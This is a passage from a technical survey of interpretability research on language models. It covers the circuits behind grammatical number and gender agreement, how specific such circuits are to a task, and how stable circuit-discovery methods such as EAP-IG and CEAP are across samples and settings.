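The Spanish circuit was very similar to the English one. The same head in layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head, and the same MLP block was important. A later block contributed more than it did in English, and some of its neurons were specific to languages other than English.

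To test whether English and Spanish share the number signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found its direction using English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. Singular verbs became plural, and subtracting the direction made plural verbs singular. The model's other likely next words stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence of sharing than similar activations, because the English direction changed the number of the Spanish verbs.

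Similar heads also appear in Gemma 7B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish answers when the subject was plural, but only weakened the model's preference when the subject was singular. The evidence comes from one family of models and two fairly similar languages.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested 29 languages and six models from five families, a much wider range. They prompted the models for the present tense of a verb after a given pronoun, as in a grammar exercise. They patched each attention head, recorded its effect and calculated how closely the pattern of effects matched between languages.

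The important heads were more alike between languages that both change the verb to match its subject. English is a useful test because "speak" changes only after "he", "she" or "it". In those cases, the pattern of heads was closer to that of languages with fuller verb endings. This suggests that a model reuses the heads for a grammatical operation when a language requires it, and makes it less likely that the heads differ simply because the languages are different.

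Gidi and colleagues also report a similarity of about 0.93 between languages in how shared heads distribute their attention. This figure is less informative than it seems because it compares only three shares (attention to the pronoun, to the verb's dictionary form and to everything else), and the last is usually by far the largest. Even languages with and without verb agreement have similar average profiles, with 69% and 76% of attention going to everything else. The study also leaves out MLP blocks, which perform much of the computation in Gemma 2B, and its exercise-like prompts contain no attractors.

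*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, by Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), uses sparse autoencoder features to trace grammatical number in English. In Pythia-70M, features for a plural noun lead to features for a plural main subject and then to features that promote a plural verb. Removing the plural features from the subject makes the model choose a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject makes it choose a plural one. Features for singular nouns and verbs are less effective. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

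Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plural and treats singular as the absence of that mark. This resembles the masculine default in the French LSTMs. It is harder to reconcile with the neuron in Gemma 2B, which actively promotes singular verbs when its value is negative. The findings concern different models and different stages of the process, so both could be right.

### Which parts of a gender circuit are known

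Researchers have not traced a comparable circuit for grammatical gender in a transformer. They have found representations of gender and a few components that may be involved, but not the full path from a noun to the adjective that agrees with it.

The best evidence concerns how models represent gender. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. It also trained a classifier for each language to detect grammatical properties from the model's activations, and used attribution patching to find the autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing the features that languages shared reduced the Llama classifiers' accuracy to 61%, averaged across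 grammatical properties rather than for gender alone.

These classifiers received activations summed over a whole sentence, so a feature could help by marking a feminine noun even if the model never used it to choose an adjective. The researchers tested features more directly by changing one at a time while the model translated a sentence. This often switched the gender in the output, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one. But they often had to set features to values well outside their normal range, and some features with a large effect on a classifier had less effect on what the model wrote. Solinsky and Pakhomov similarly found features active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M that did not affect the verb.

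In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate grammatical gender from cultural associations. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and writers often associate the moon with softness, while "sol" (sun) is masculine and is associated with strength. Xiao and Li collected about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French and placed them in neutral sentences. They judged a gender direction to be good if removing it made inanimate nouns less gendered but preserved the difference between "actor" and "actriz" (actress). By this measure, subtracting the average vector for feminine nouns from the average for masculine ones gave a better direction than two trained classifiers did.

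Xiao and Li used encoder models, which read the whole sentence at once, and did not test whether the direction affects word choice. Their sentences also include articles that match the noun's gender, so the direction may partly reflect a nearby "el" or "la", and not only the gender the model has learned for the noun.

There is less evidence about how gender information moves between words. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) identifies attention heads in Llama 2 and two translation models based on it that attend from a translated profession to a word revealing the person's gender. One head in layer 15 gave a feminine cue 11% of its attention in Llama 2, 17% in the first translation model and 19% in the version further trained to follow instructions. Feminine cues often received more attention than masculine ones, as expected if masculine is the default. However, attention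 weights alone don't show that a head affects the translation, and this task again concerns people's gender.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (*Understanding or Memorizing?*, 2026) studied how language models produce German articles, whose form depends on both gender and case (the noun's role in the sentence). For example, "der" is the masculine article for a subject but the feminine one for an indirect object. They learned changes to a model's parameters that replace one article with another in a particular combination of gender and case. These changes often affected unrelated combinations too, and different changes shared many of their most affected neurons. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of a strict rule. The shared neurons are weak evidence for this by themselves, since some of them may help to produce any article.

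Researchers have not yet identified which attention heads in a transformer carry a noun's gender past an attractor (an intervening noun of a different gender), or which neurons use that gender to produce "verte" instead of "vert". They also don't know whether the model uses the same components for articles, adjectives and participles, or how faithfully a circuit made of these heads and neurons would reproduce the model's behavior.

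The methods that worked for number could address these questions if the prompts were chosen carefully. Replacing "la table" with "le lit" changes the article as well as the noun, so a search might find a circuit that just copies gender from the article. French prompts can avoid this because "le" and "la" both become "l'" before a vowel sound. Sukumaran and colleagues used this in some of their training sentences to hide the gender of their invented nouns. For a circuit search, "l'école est" (the school is) and "l'hôtel est" (the hotel is) would be a suitable pair, since only the noun determines whether the next word should be "verte" or "vert".

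## Whether a circuit belongs to one task

A faithful circuit for choosing "she" or "he" may still consist mostly of parts that the model needs for almost any English sentence. To find out whether a circuit is specific to one task, researchers count the parts it shares with other circuits, run it on other tasks, or remove it and see which tasks the model does worse on.

### Three tests of specificity

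The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU = parts in both circuits / parts in either circuit

The intersection over union (IoU) of two circuits is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing, but a difference in size lowers it. Suppose one circuit has 100 edges, another has 400, and they share 80. Together they contain 420 different edges, so the IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, even though 80% of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. If the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the IoU would still be only 100/400, or 0.25.

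Researchers can instead report recall, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains. Here the larger circuit contains 80% of the smaller one's parts, and the smaller contains 20% of the larger one's. Recall favours large circuits, since a circuit that contained the whole model would have perfect recall for every task.

Both measures count all parts equally, but two circuits might share only a few edges that account for most of each circuit's effect. Cross-task faithfulness takes this into account by computing the ordinary faithfulness score for one task using the edges of another task's circuit. For example, an experimenter could run the circuit for verb agreement on "The heroine went home because" and measure how much of the preference for "she" remains.

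The third test removes one task's circuit and measures accuracy on another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, summarise the result as a specificity gap:

gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

If removing the pronoun circuit lowered accuracy on pronouns by 60 points, and removing other circuits lowered it by 20 points on average, the gap would be 40 points. A gap near 0 would mean that the pronoun circuit matters no more for pronouns than the other circuits do.

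Cross-task faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, while removal tests whether it is necessary, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model uses the same early MLP blocks to process the noun for both pronouns and verb agreement, but different attention heads to choose the answer. Removing either circuit would break both tasks, but neither circuit could perform the other's task because it would lack the right heads.

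### Pronouns among ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits to test an idea from neuroscience. Some researchers argue that the human brain has a network that responds to language but not to arithmetic, music or reasoning, and that this network handles both grammar and word meaning. If language models have developed a similar division, their circuits for linguistic tasks should resemble one another and differ from their circuits for other tasks.

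Five of the ten tasks concern the form of language: matching a verb to its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, choosing between "ever" and "never", naming a category ("Roses are a type of") and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple. For each task in each of five models, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.

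The median intersection over union (IoU) between two tasks' circuits was 0.11. The median was slightly higher for two linguistic tasks (0.15) than for two non-linguistic tasks or a mixed pair (both 0.11). The clearest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to. These results are weak evidence for a single language network.

Nearly all the overlaps were larger than expected if every edge were equally likely to enter a circuit, but some edges enter circuits far more often than others. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and the edges common to all the circuits mostly ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared structure an "MLP backbone". It runs through the whole depth of the model, so it isn't just an early stage that prepares the input. Leaving it out lowered the median IoU only from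 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of circuits must share other parts too.

Cross-task faithfulness separated linguistic from non-linguistic tasks more clearly. Linguistic circuits had a median score of 0.11 on other linguistic tasks, and non-linguistic circuits had a median of 0.14 on other non-linguistic tasks. When circuits from one group were tested on tasks from the other, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. All of these scores are low. At 0.11, the model's output is much closer to the answer for the corrupted prompt than to the correct answer.

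The overall pattern of scores is the better evidence for a division. Hanna and colleagues scored every circuit on each task, then grouped tasks whose scores were similar across circuits. The five linguistic tasks formed a group of their own. This also happened when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single numbers in the components' outputs.

The pronoun task was easy for all five models, which preferred the right pronoun in 98–100% of prompts. Its circuit was small, and most other tasks' circuits contained much of it. Among the circuits made of whole components, those for verb agreement and for "ever" and "never" also performed the pronoun task relatively well.

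### How far the pronoun circuit transfers

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give exact scores for a similar task, with prompts such as "The mother cried because". They compared it with verb agreement, naming categories and seven other tasks. Six of those seven involve arithmetic expressions or word problems, and in the last the model identifies a key word in a short sentence. Each circuit consists of the 2.5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores.

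The table shows cross-task faithfulness. The last column gives the highest score on pronouns among the circuits for the seven other tasks.

| Model | Pronoun circuit on pronouns | Pronoun circuit on verbs | Verb circuit on pronouns | Category circuit on pronouns | Best other circuit on pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
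| Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The arithmetic circuits are almost useless for choosing a pronoun. They score 0.05 or less, which means the model still answers as if "mother" were "father". So although most circuits contain much of the pronoun circuit, the parts they contain may be mostly general ones, such as the MLP backbone, without the few edges that carry gender.

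Only the circuit for verb agreement comes close to performing the pronoun task. In four of the models it scored 0.48 to 0.60, roughly the point where the model has no preference between "she" and "he". It therefore carries a substantial part of the gender signal, but not enough to choose the right pronoun reliably. In Gemma it carries hardly any.

Transfer in the other direction varies even more, from 0.09 in Qwen3-4B to 0.94 in Llama. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether pronouns and verbs share a mechanism for agreement, depending on which of these two models they studied. Even in Llama, the pronoun circuit scored well below the verb circuit's 1.60 on the verb task.

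Some apparent transfer between tasks is misleading. The pronoun circuit scored between 0.21 and 0.42 at identifying which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. Most of the other circuits had similar scores, and even the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 to 0.57. A score of 0.4 here probably means the model has little preference for either answer, so it isn't evidence that arithmetic and pronouns share a mechanism.

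Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The skill an arithmetic problem required mattered more than its wording. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in digits scored 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 scored by the circuit for sums written in words.

### Components that every task needs

Earlier researchers often took shared components as a sign that a model performs two tasks in the same way. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the two-name task with a task about the colours of objects. In GPT-2 medium, 78% of the attention heads in the two-name circuit were also in the circuit for the colour task. Li and Subramani point out that this could happen either because the tasks share a method or because the model needs the same heads for every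 task.

To separate these explanations, they included tasks with little in common: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the two-name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science exam questions. Neither sentiment nor gender agreement was among them. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, score every part of the model and keep the top 10% as that example's circuit.
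2. Put a part in the task circuit if it appears in at least half of the examples' circuits.
3. Measure consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

   reuse = (1/n) Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

   where S is the task circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i.
4. Set the task circuit's outputs to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples. Compare the damage with that from removing other tasks' circuits, and from removing random parts of the same number and type.

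They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single neurons inside the MLP blocks, using EAP-IG and RelP. In the table, reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages. The fourth column shows how much more accuracy the model lost than it did with random parts, as a share of its original accuracy.

| Parts | Search method | Reuse across examples | Extra damage compared with random parts | Specificity gap |
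|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific to one task. With EAP-IG, removing the circuit for addition harmed addition about as much as removing the circuit for science questions did. By contrast, removing a neuron circuit mainly harms its own task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next.

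Component circuits overlap so much partly because of their size. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an IoU of at least 22/26, or 0.85. In the Gemma models, true-or-false logic and the two-name task had identical circuits.

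Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to disable it completely. If accuracy falls to zero whichever circuit is removed, the gap will be zero, even if one circuit contains a few parts that matter only for its own task. So the 0.7-point gap shows that these circuits are too coarse to isolate a task, but not that the model has no task-specific components.

Li and Subramani looked for components specific to one task by splitting each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other circuits, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks at least as much as the circuit's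 own task.

The shared parts seem to have general functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attends to whichever words matter for the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in the two-name task, so finding it in a pronoun circuit would not show that it represents gender.

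### Why neurons recur so little

A task can have the same form in every example while its content changes. In the two-name task, the right answer might be "Mary" in one sentence and "Tom" in the next, so different neurons may be important each time.

Li and Subramani found this pattern with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the 256 features that were important in at least half of the two-name examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they removed the most important features for each example, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes that name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

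Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. As a share of the original accuracy, the specificity gap was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were only about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

Gender agreement might give more consistent neuron circuits than the two-name task because the answer is always one of two pronouns. As one sign of this, Veloso and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo that promotes "she" after names, family words and professions. A sentiment circuit could vary more if different neurons respond to "moving", "hilarious" and "well acted". None of these studies tests sentiment, so both expectations still need checking.

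### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report that language models use many of the same units for different grammatical phenomena. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as a sentence that correctly uses "herself" and another that wrongly uses "himself" in its place.

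Their units are single numbers in the residual stream at a particular layer. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignoring its sign. They ranked the units with Welch's t-statistic:

t = (a₁ − a₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average sizes for the two groups, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. A high value means the difference between the averages is large compared with the unit's normal variation. They kept the top 1% of units for each phenomenon.

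The table shows the percentage of units that two phenomena share, averaged over seven models. Chance would give 1%.

| Kind of agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor ("herself") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

The anaphor figures are the most relevant to gender. This category contains only two phenomena, gender ("herself" or "himself") and number ("herself" or "themselves"), so the 23% is the overlap between them. Gender and number agreement share far more units than chance would produce, but most of the units selected for one aren't selected for the other.

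The units do not seem to form a general system for grammar, because no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The units also differed between languages. In Gemma 3 4B, the units for Russian agreement and English agreement overlapped by an average of 10%. For the distinction between "he" and "she" in written Chinese, the overlap with English agreement was 0.9%, which is no more than chance.

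### The objection about outliers

Before this study appeared, Hanna and colleagues had criticised the localisation method as used by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who looked for language units by comparing activations on sentences with activations on lists of non-words. Some units have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so a method based on differences in activation may select them just because their values are large. Merely storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so damage from ablating the selected units may mean only that the method has found outliers.

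Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same approach but added several controls. In one, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them as ungrammatical. If the method always selected the same units with unusually large activations, it should have returned similar units for different halves of this data. The overlap was only 1.03%, compared with 63–95% for the real phenomena. A large activation is therefore not enough for a unit to be selected, partly because the t-statistic also accounts for how much the activation varies.

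This control doesn't rule out outliers that respond to a real difference between the sentences, and zeroing them could harm the model for reasons unrelated to grammar. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but a random selection will contain few outliers. Using average values instead of zeros lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, a much smaller gap. The effect also varied between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

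Ablating the units for one phenomenon and testing the model on another would be more informative. If removing the units for verb agreement harmed performance on "herself" more than on unrelated grammar, that would show that the shared units matter for agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested only the phenomenon for which they had selected the units, so their evidence that agreement shares a mechanism comes only from overlap between the sets of units.

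Another control tested whether the units respond to grammar or to any change of wording. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency that kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is slightly less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement (15–23%), but more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar (6–8%). Some of the overlap may therefore occur because the units respond to changed words, since the ungrammatical sentences also differ in wording.

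### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies define circuits and test them in different ways.

| Study | Parts compared | Size of each circuit | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges, components and output values | Smallest with 85% faithfulness | Overlap, patching |
| Kisako and colleagues | Edges | Top 2.5% or 5%, or smallest above 85% faithfulness | Overlap, patching |
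| Li and Subramani | Components, MLP neurons and features | Parts in at least half of the examples' top 10% | Overlap, zeros or averages |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Values in the residual stream | Top 1% | Overlap, zeros or averages |

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe similar numbers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues divide the number of shared units by the size of one set, whereas the IoU divides it by the size of both sets combined. For two sets of equal size that share a proportion s of their members, the conversion is

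IoU = s / (2 − s)

The 15–23% overlap between different kinds of agreement corresponds to an IoU of about 0.08 to 0.13. Hanna and colleagues call a median IoU of 0.11 low. Both overlaps are well above chance, but most parts are not shared in either case.

Two circuits can also share a component without sharing its edges. For example, both can contain the same MLP block but connect it to different attention heads. This is how every circuit in Hanna and colleagues' study could contain all the MLP blocks while the median edge overlap was only 0.11.

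But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of Li and Subramani's component circuits also overlapped little. With EAP-IG, the average IoU between their component circuits for different tasks was 0.56. One reason may be that they scored each part by its effect on the log-probability of the right answer alone, which can also pick up parts that promote every possible answer. For most of its tasks, the other study compares right and wrong answers.

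The circuit found also depends on the search method. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an IoU of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Some of the apparent overlap between tasks may therefore reflect which components EAP-IG tends to select.

Results for "neurons" are even harder to compare because papers define the term differently. Li and Subramani, like Arora and colleagues, use it for the inner values of MLP blocks, while Hanna and colleagues use it for the numbers in each component's output vector. A finding that one kind of neuron is specific to a task may not apply to the other.

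Li and Subramani's choice to zero parts of the model explains little of their result. Zeroing a part should make circuits look less specific, because it also removes whatever the part does for English sentences in general, which patching leaves in place. But when they repeated their tests with average values from corrupted prompts, which preserve constant contributions as patching does, the gap for EAP-IG's component circuits rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points.

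Using the same circuit size for every task can make circuits seem more alike than they are. A circuit with 2.5% of the edges may be larger than an easy task needs and too small for a hard one. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for writing out an arithmetic expression in words had a faithfulness of 0.98 on its own task, while the circuit for calculating the result reached only 0.60 on its own. The writing circuit also scored 0.48 on calculation. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuits above 85% faithfulness, circuits transferred less between tasks in this way, and the separation between language and arithmetic became clearer. They suggest that the larger writing circuits included unnecessary edges.

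"Consistent" also has two meanings. Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged over 500 sentence pairs in each half of their data and found that 63–95% of the selected units were the same. Li and Subramani compared single examples and found that a median of about 4% of neurons were reused. Both can be true, because an average over hundreds of sentences can be stable even when the important neurons differ from one sentence to the next.

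## Whether a repeated search finds the same circuit

A researcher normally runs a circuit search once and gets one subgraph. With other prompts or settings the search might have returned a different one, so the result is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put this formally. For a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, the importance of an edge e is the change in the output Y when only that edge carries its corrupted value:

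S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, e from x′) − Y(x, e from x)

Researchers want the average of S over every prompt that poses the task. They have only the average over a sample, and a rule that turns those averages into a list of edges. Several choices can change the list:

- **Sample:** which nouns or names happen to be in the prompts.
- **Template:** for example, "The heroine went home because" or "The heroine is nice, isn't".
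- **Corruption:** whether "heroine" becomes "hero", "person" or random noise.
- **Ablation:** whether the excluded parts receive zeros, averages or values from the corrupted prompt.
- **Metric:** logit difference, probability or KL divergence.
- **Search method:** EAP-IG and RelP, for instance, gave component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23 in Li and Subramani's tests.

### New samples of the same task

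Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's importance varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with EAP's estimates. Averaging reduces this noise, since the standard error over 100 independent prompts is a tenth of the standard deviation. But the cut-off then keeps or drops each edge, so small differences between averages can decide whether an edge is in the circuit.

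They also ran EAP-IG repeatedly and measured the overlap (Jaccard index) between the whole circuits it found, varying the data in three ways. The first, bootstrap resampling, draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, so each of the 100 new datasets omits about a third of the original prompts. The second method generates new prompts with the same program, and the third paraphrases them.

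| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Two names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
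| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average reported | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. At the lowest bootstrap figure, 0.33, they share half.

Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new prompts did, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. On the two-name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than the resampling, and 0.561 may overstate how much sampling alone changes a circuit.

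Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Llama's circuits overlapped less than GPT-2's on both tasks where the table allows a comparison, but the largest model had only about 1 billion parameters. Many of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations of the model's behavior. On verb agreement, their predictions differed from the model's on at least three quarters of the bootstrap prompts. The instability of circuits that cannot do the task is weak evidence about how stable adequate circuits would be.

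### Changing the settings

Overlap fell further when the data stayed fixed and the search changed. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits from two versions of EAP-IG on the Greater-Than task had an overlap of 0.086. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for the clean values. On the two-name task, the circuits from EAP-IG and from the simpler method that averages gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts had an overlap of 0.071.

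These circuits were so small that a single edge can noticeably change the index. The first pair had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The second pair had 6 and 9 edges and shared one. The full graph has 386,713 edges, so even one shared edge is more than chance would produce, but the circuits in each pair are clearly different.

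A larger experiment in GPT-2 small suggests that a stable core may exist. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80%, including the edges from the 11th MLP block and from head 9.9 to the logits. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could score badly even if only its weaker connections change, a possibility Méloux and colleagues raise.

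### A steadier way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG computes its scores. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the activation on an edge can change quickly at some points and hardly at all at others. EAP-IG ignores this, because it multiplies the total change by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), multiplies each gradient by the change that happens at that step:

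CEAP score = Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is one number in the edge's activation after k of K steps, g_k is the gradient at that point, and the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1. An edge's score is the total of these sums over all the numbers in its activation.

Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 3, then rises to 2 over the second half, where the gradient averages 1. The rise changes the output by 2 × 1 = 2, which is CEAP's score if the steps are small enough. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole path, including the half where the activation didn't change, so it multiplies the rise of 2 by an average gradient of 2 and gets 4.

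Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while EAP-IG may rank them differently. The proof doesn't cover branches that depend on one another, as when a head needs information from two earlier heads at once.

The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each method was run on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task, and its four circuits were compared one template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did in some cases and about as much in others, depending on the model, template and circuit size. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG, so the comparison doesn't show how stable an ordinary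 five-step search is.

### Different templates, different circuits

Some differences between circuits exist in the model itself, so better scoring can't remove them. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, and they overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

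Some of these templates differ in more than wording, even when they could both be called subject–verb agreement. In "The keys from the cabinets", the next verb must agree with the first noun, but in "The keys that the cabinet" it must agree with the second. Only the first prompt requires the model to skip the nearer noun, so a model might reasonably use different heads for the two.

This also helps explain why Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. An average over many templates can stay similar even if the model uses different edges for each template.

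The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to change a model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit they had found on a different prompt. This should have encouraged plural verbs, but it made the model more likely to choose a singular one. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every possible template.

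They also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, in the hope that such models would have one compact circuit per task. The overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser. But for one of the coding tasks, the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the circuits may have overlapped more simply because there were fewer parts to choose from.

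### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a single circuit search on two unrelated tasks at once. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other listed which object was in which box, then asked what one box contained. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness.

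| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both at least as well as the specialised ones because the search had combined two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

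The usual procedure can combine edges from different mechanisms into one circuit. If an edge has a score of 8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 4, which may still be enough for inclusion. The faithfulness test then checks only whether the included edges are sufficient. On an addition prompt, the addition edges produce the answer, and the box edges just have to not interfere. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that the circuit contains a working mechanism for most of the prompts, but not that the mechanism is the same each time.

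The same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than they expected from sampling variation.

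| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. This total mostly reflects one task, since 101 of the pairs concern boxes. Variants of the repeated-sequence task always shared a working circuit. In one large failure, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for retrieving the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

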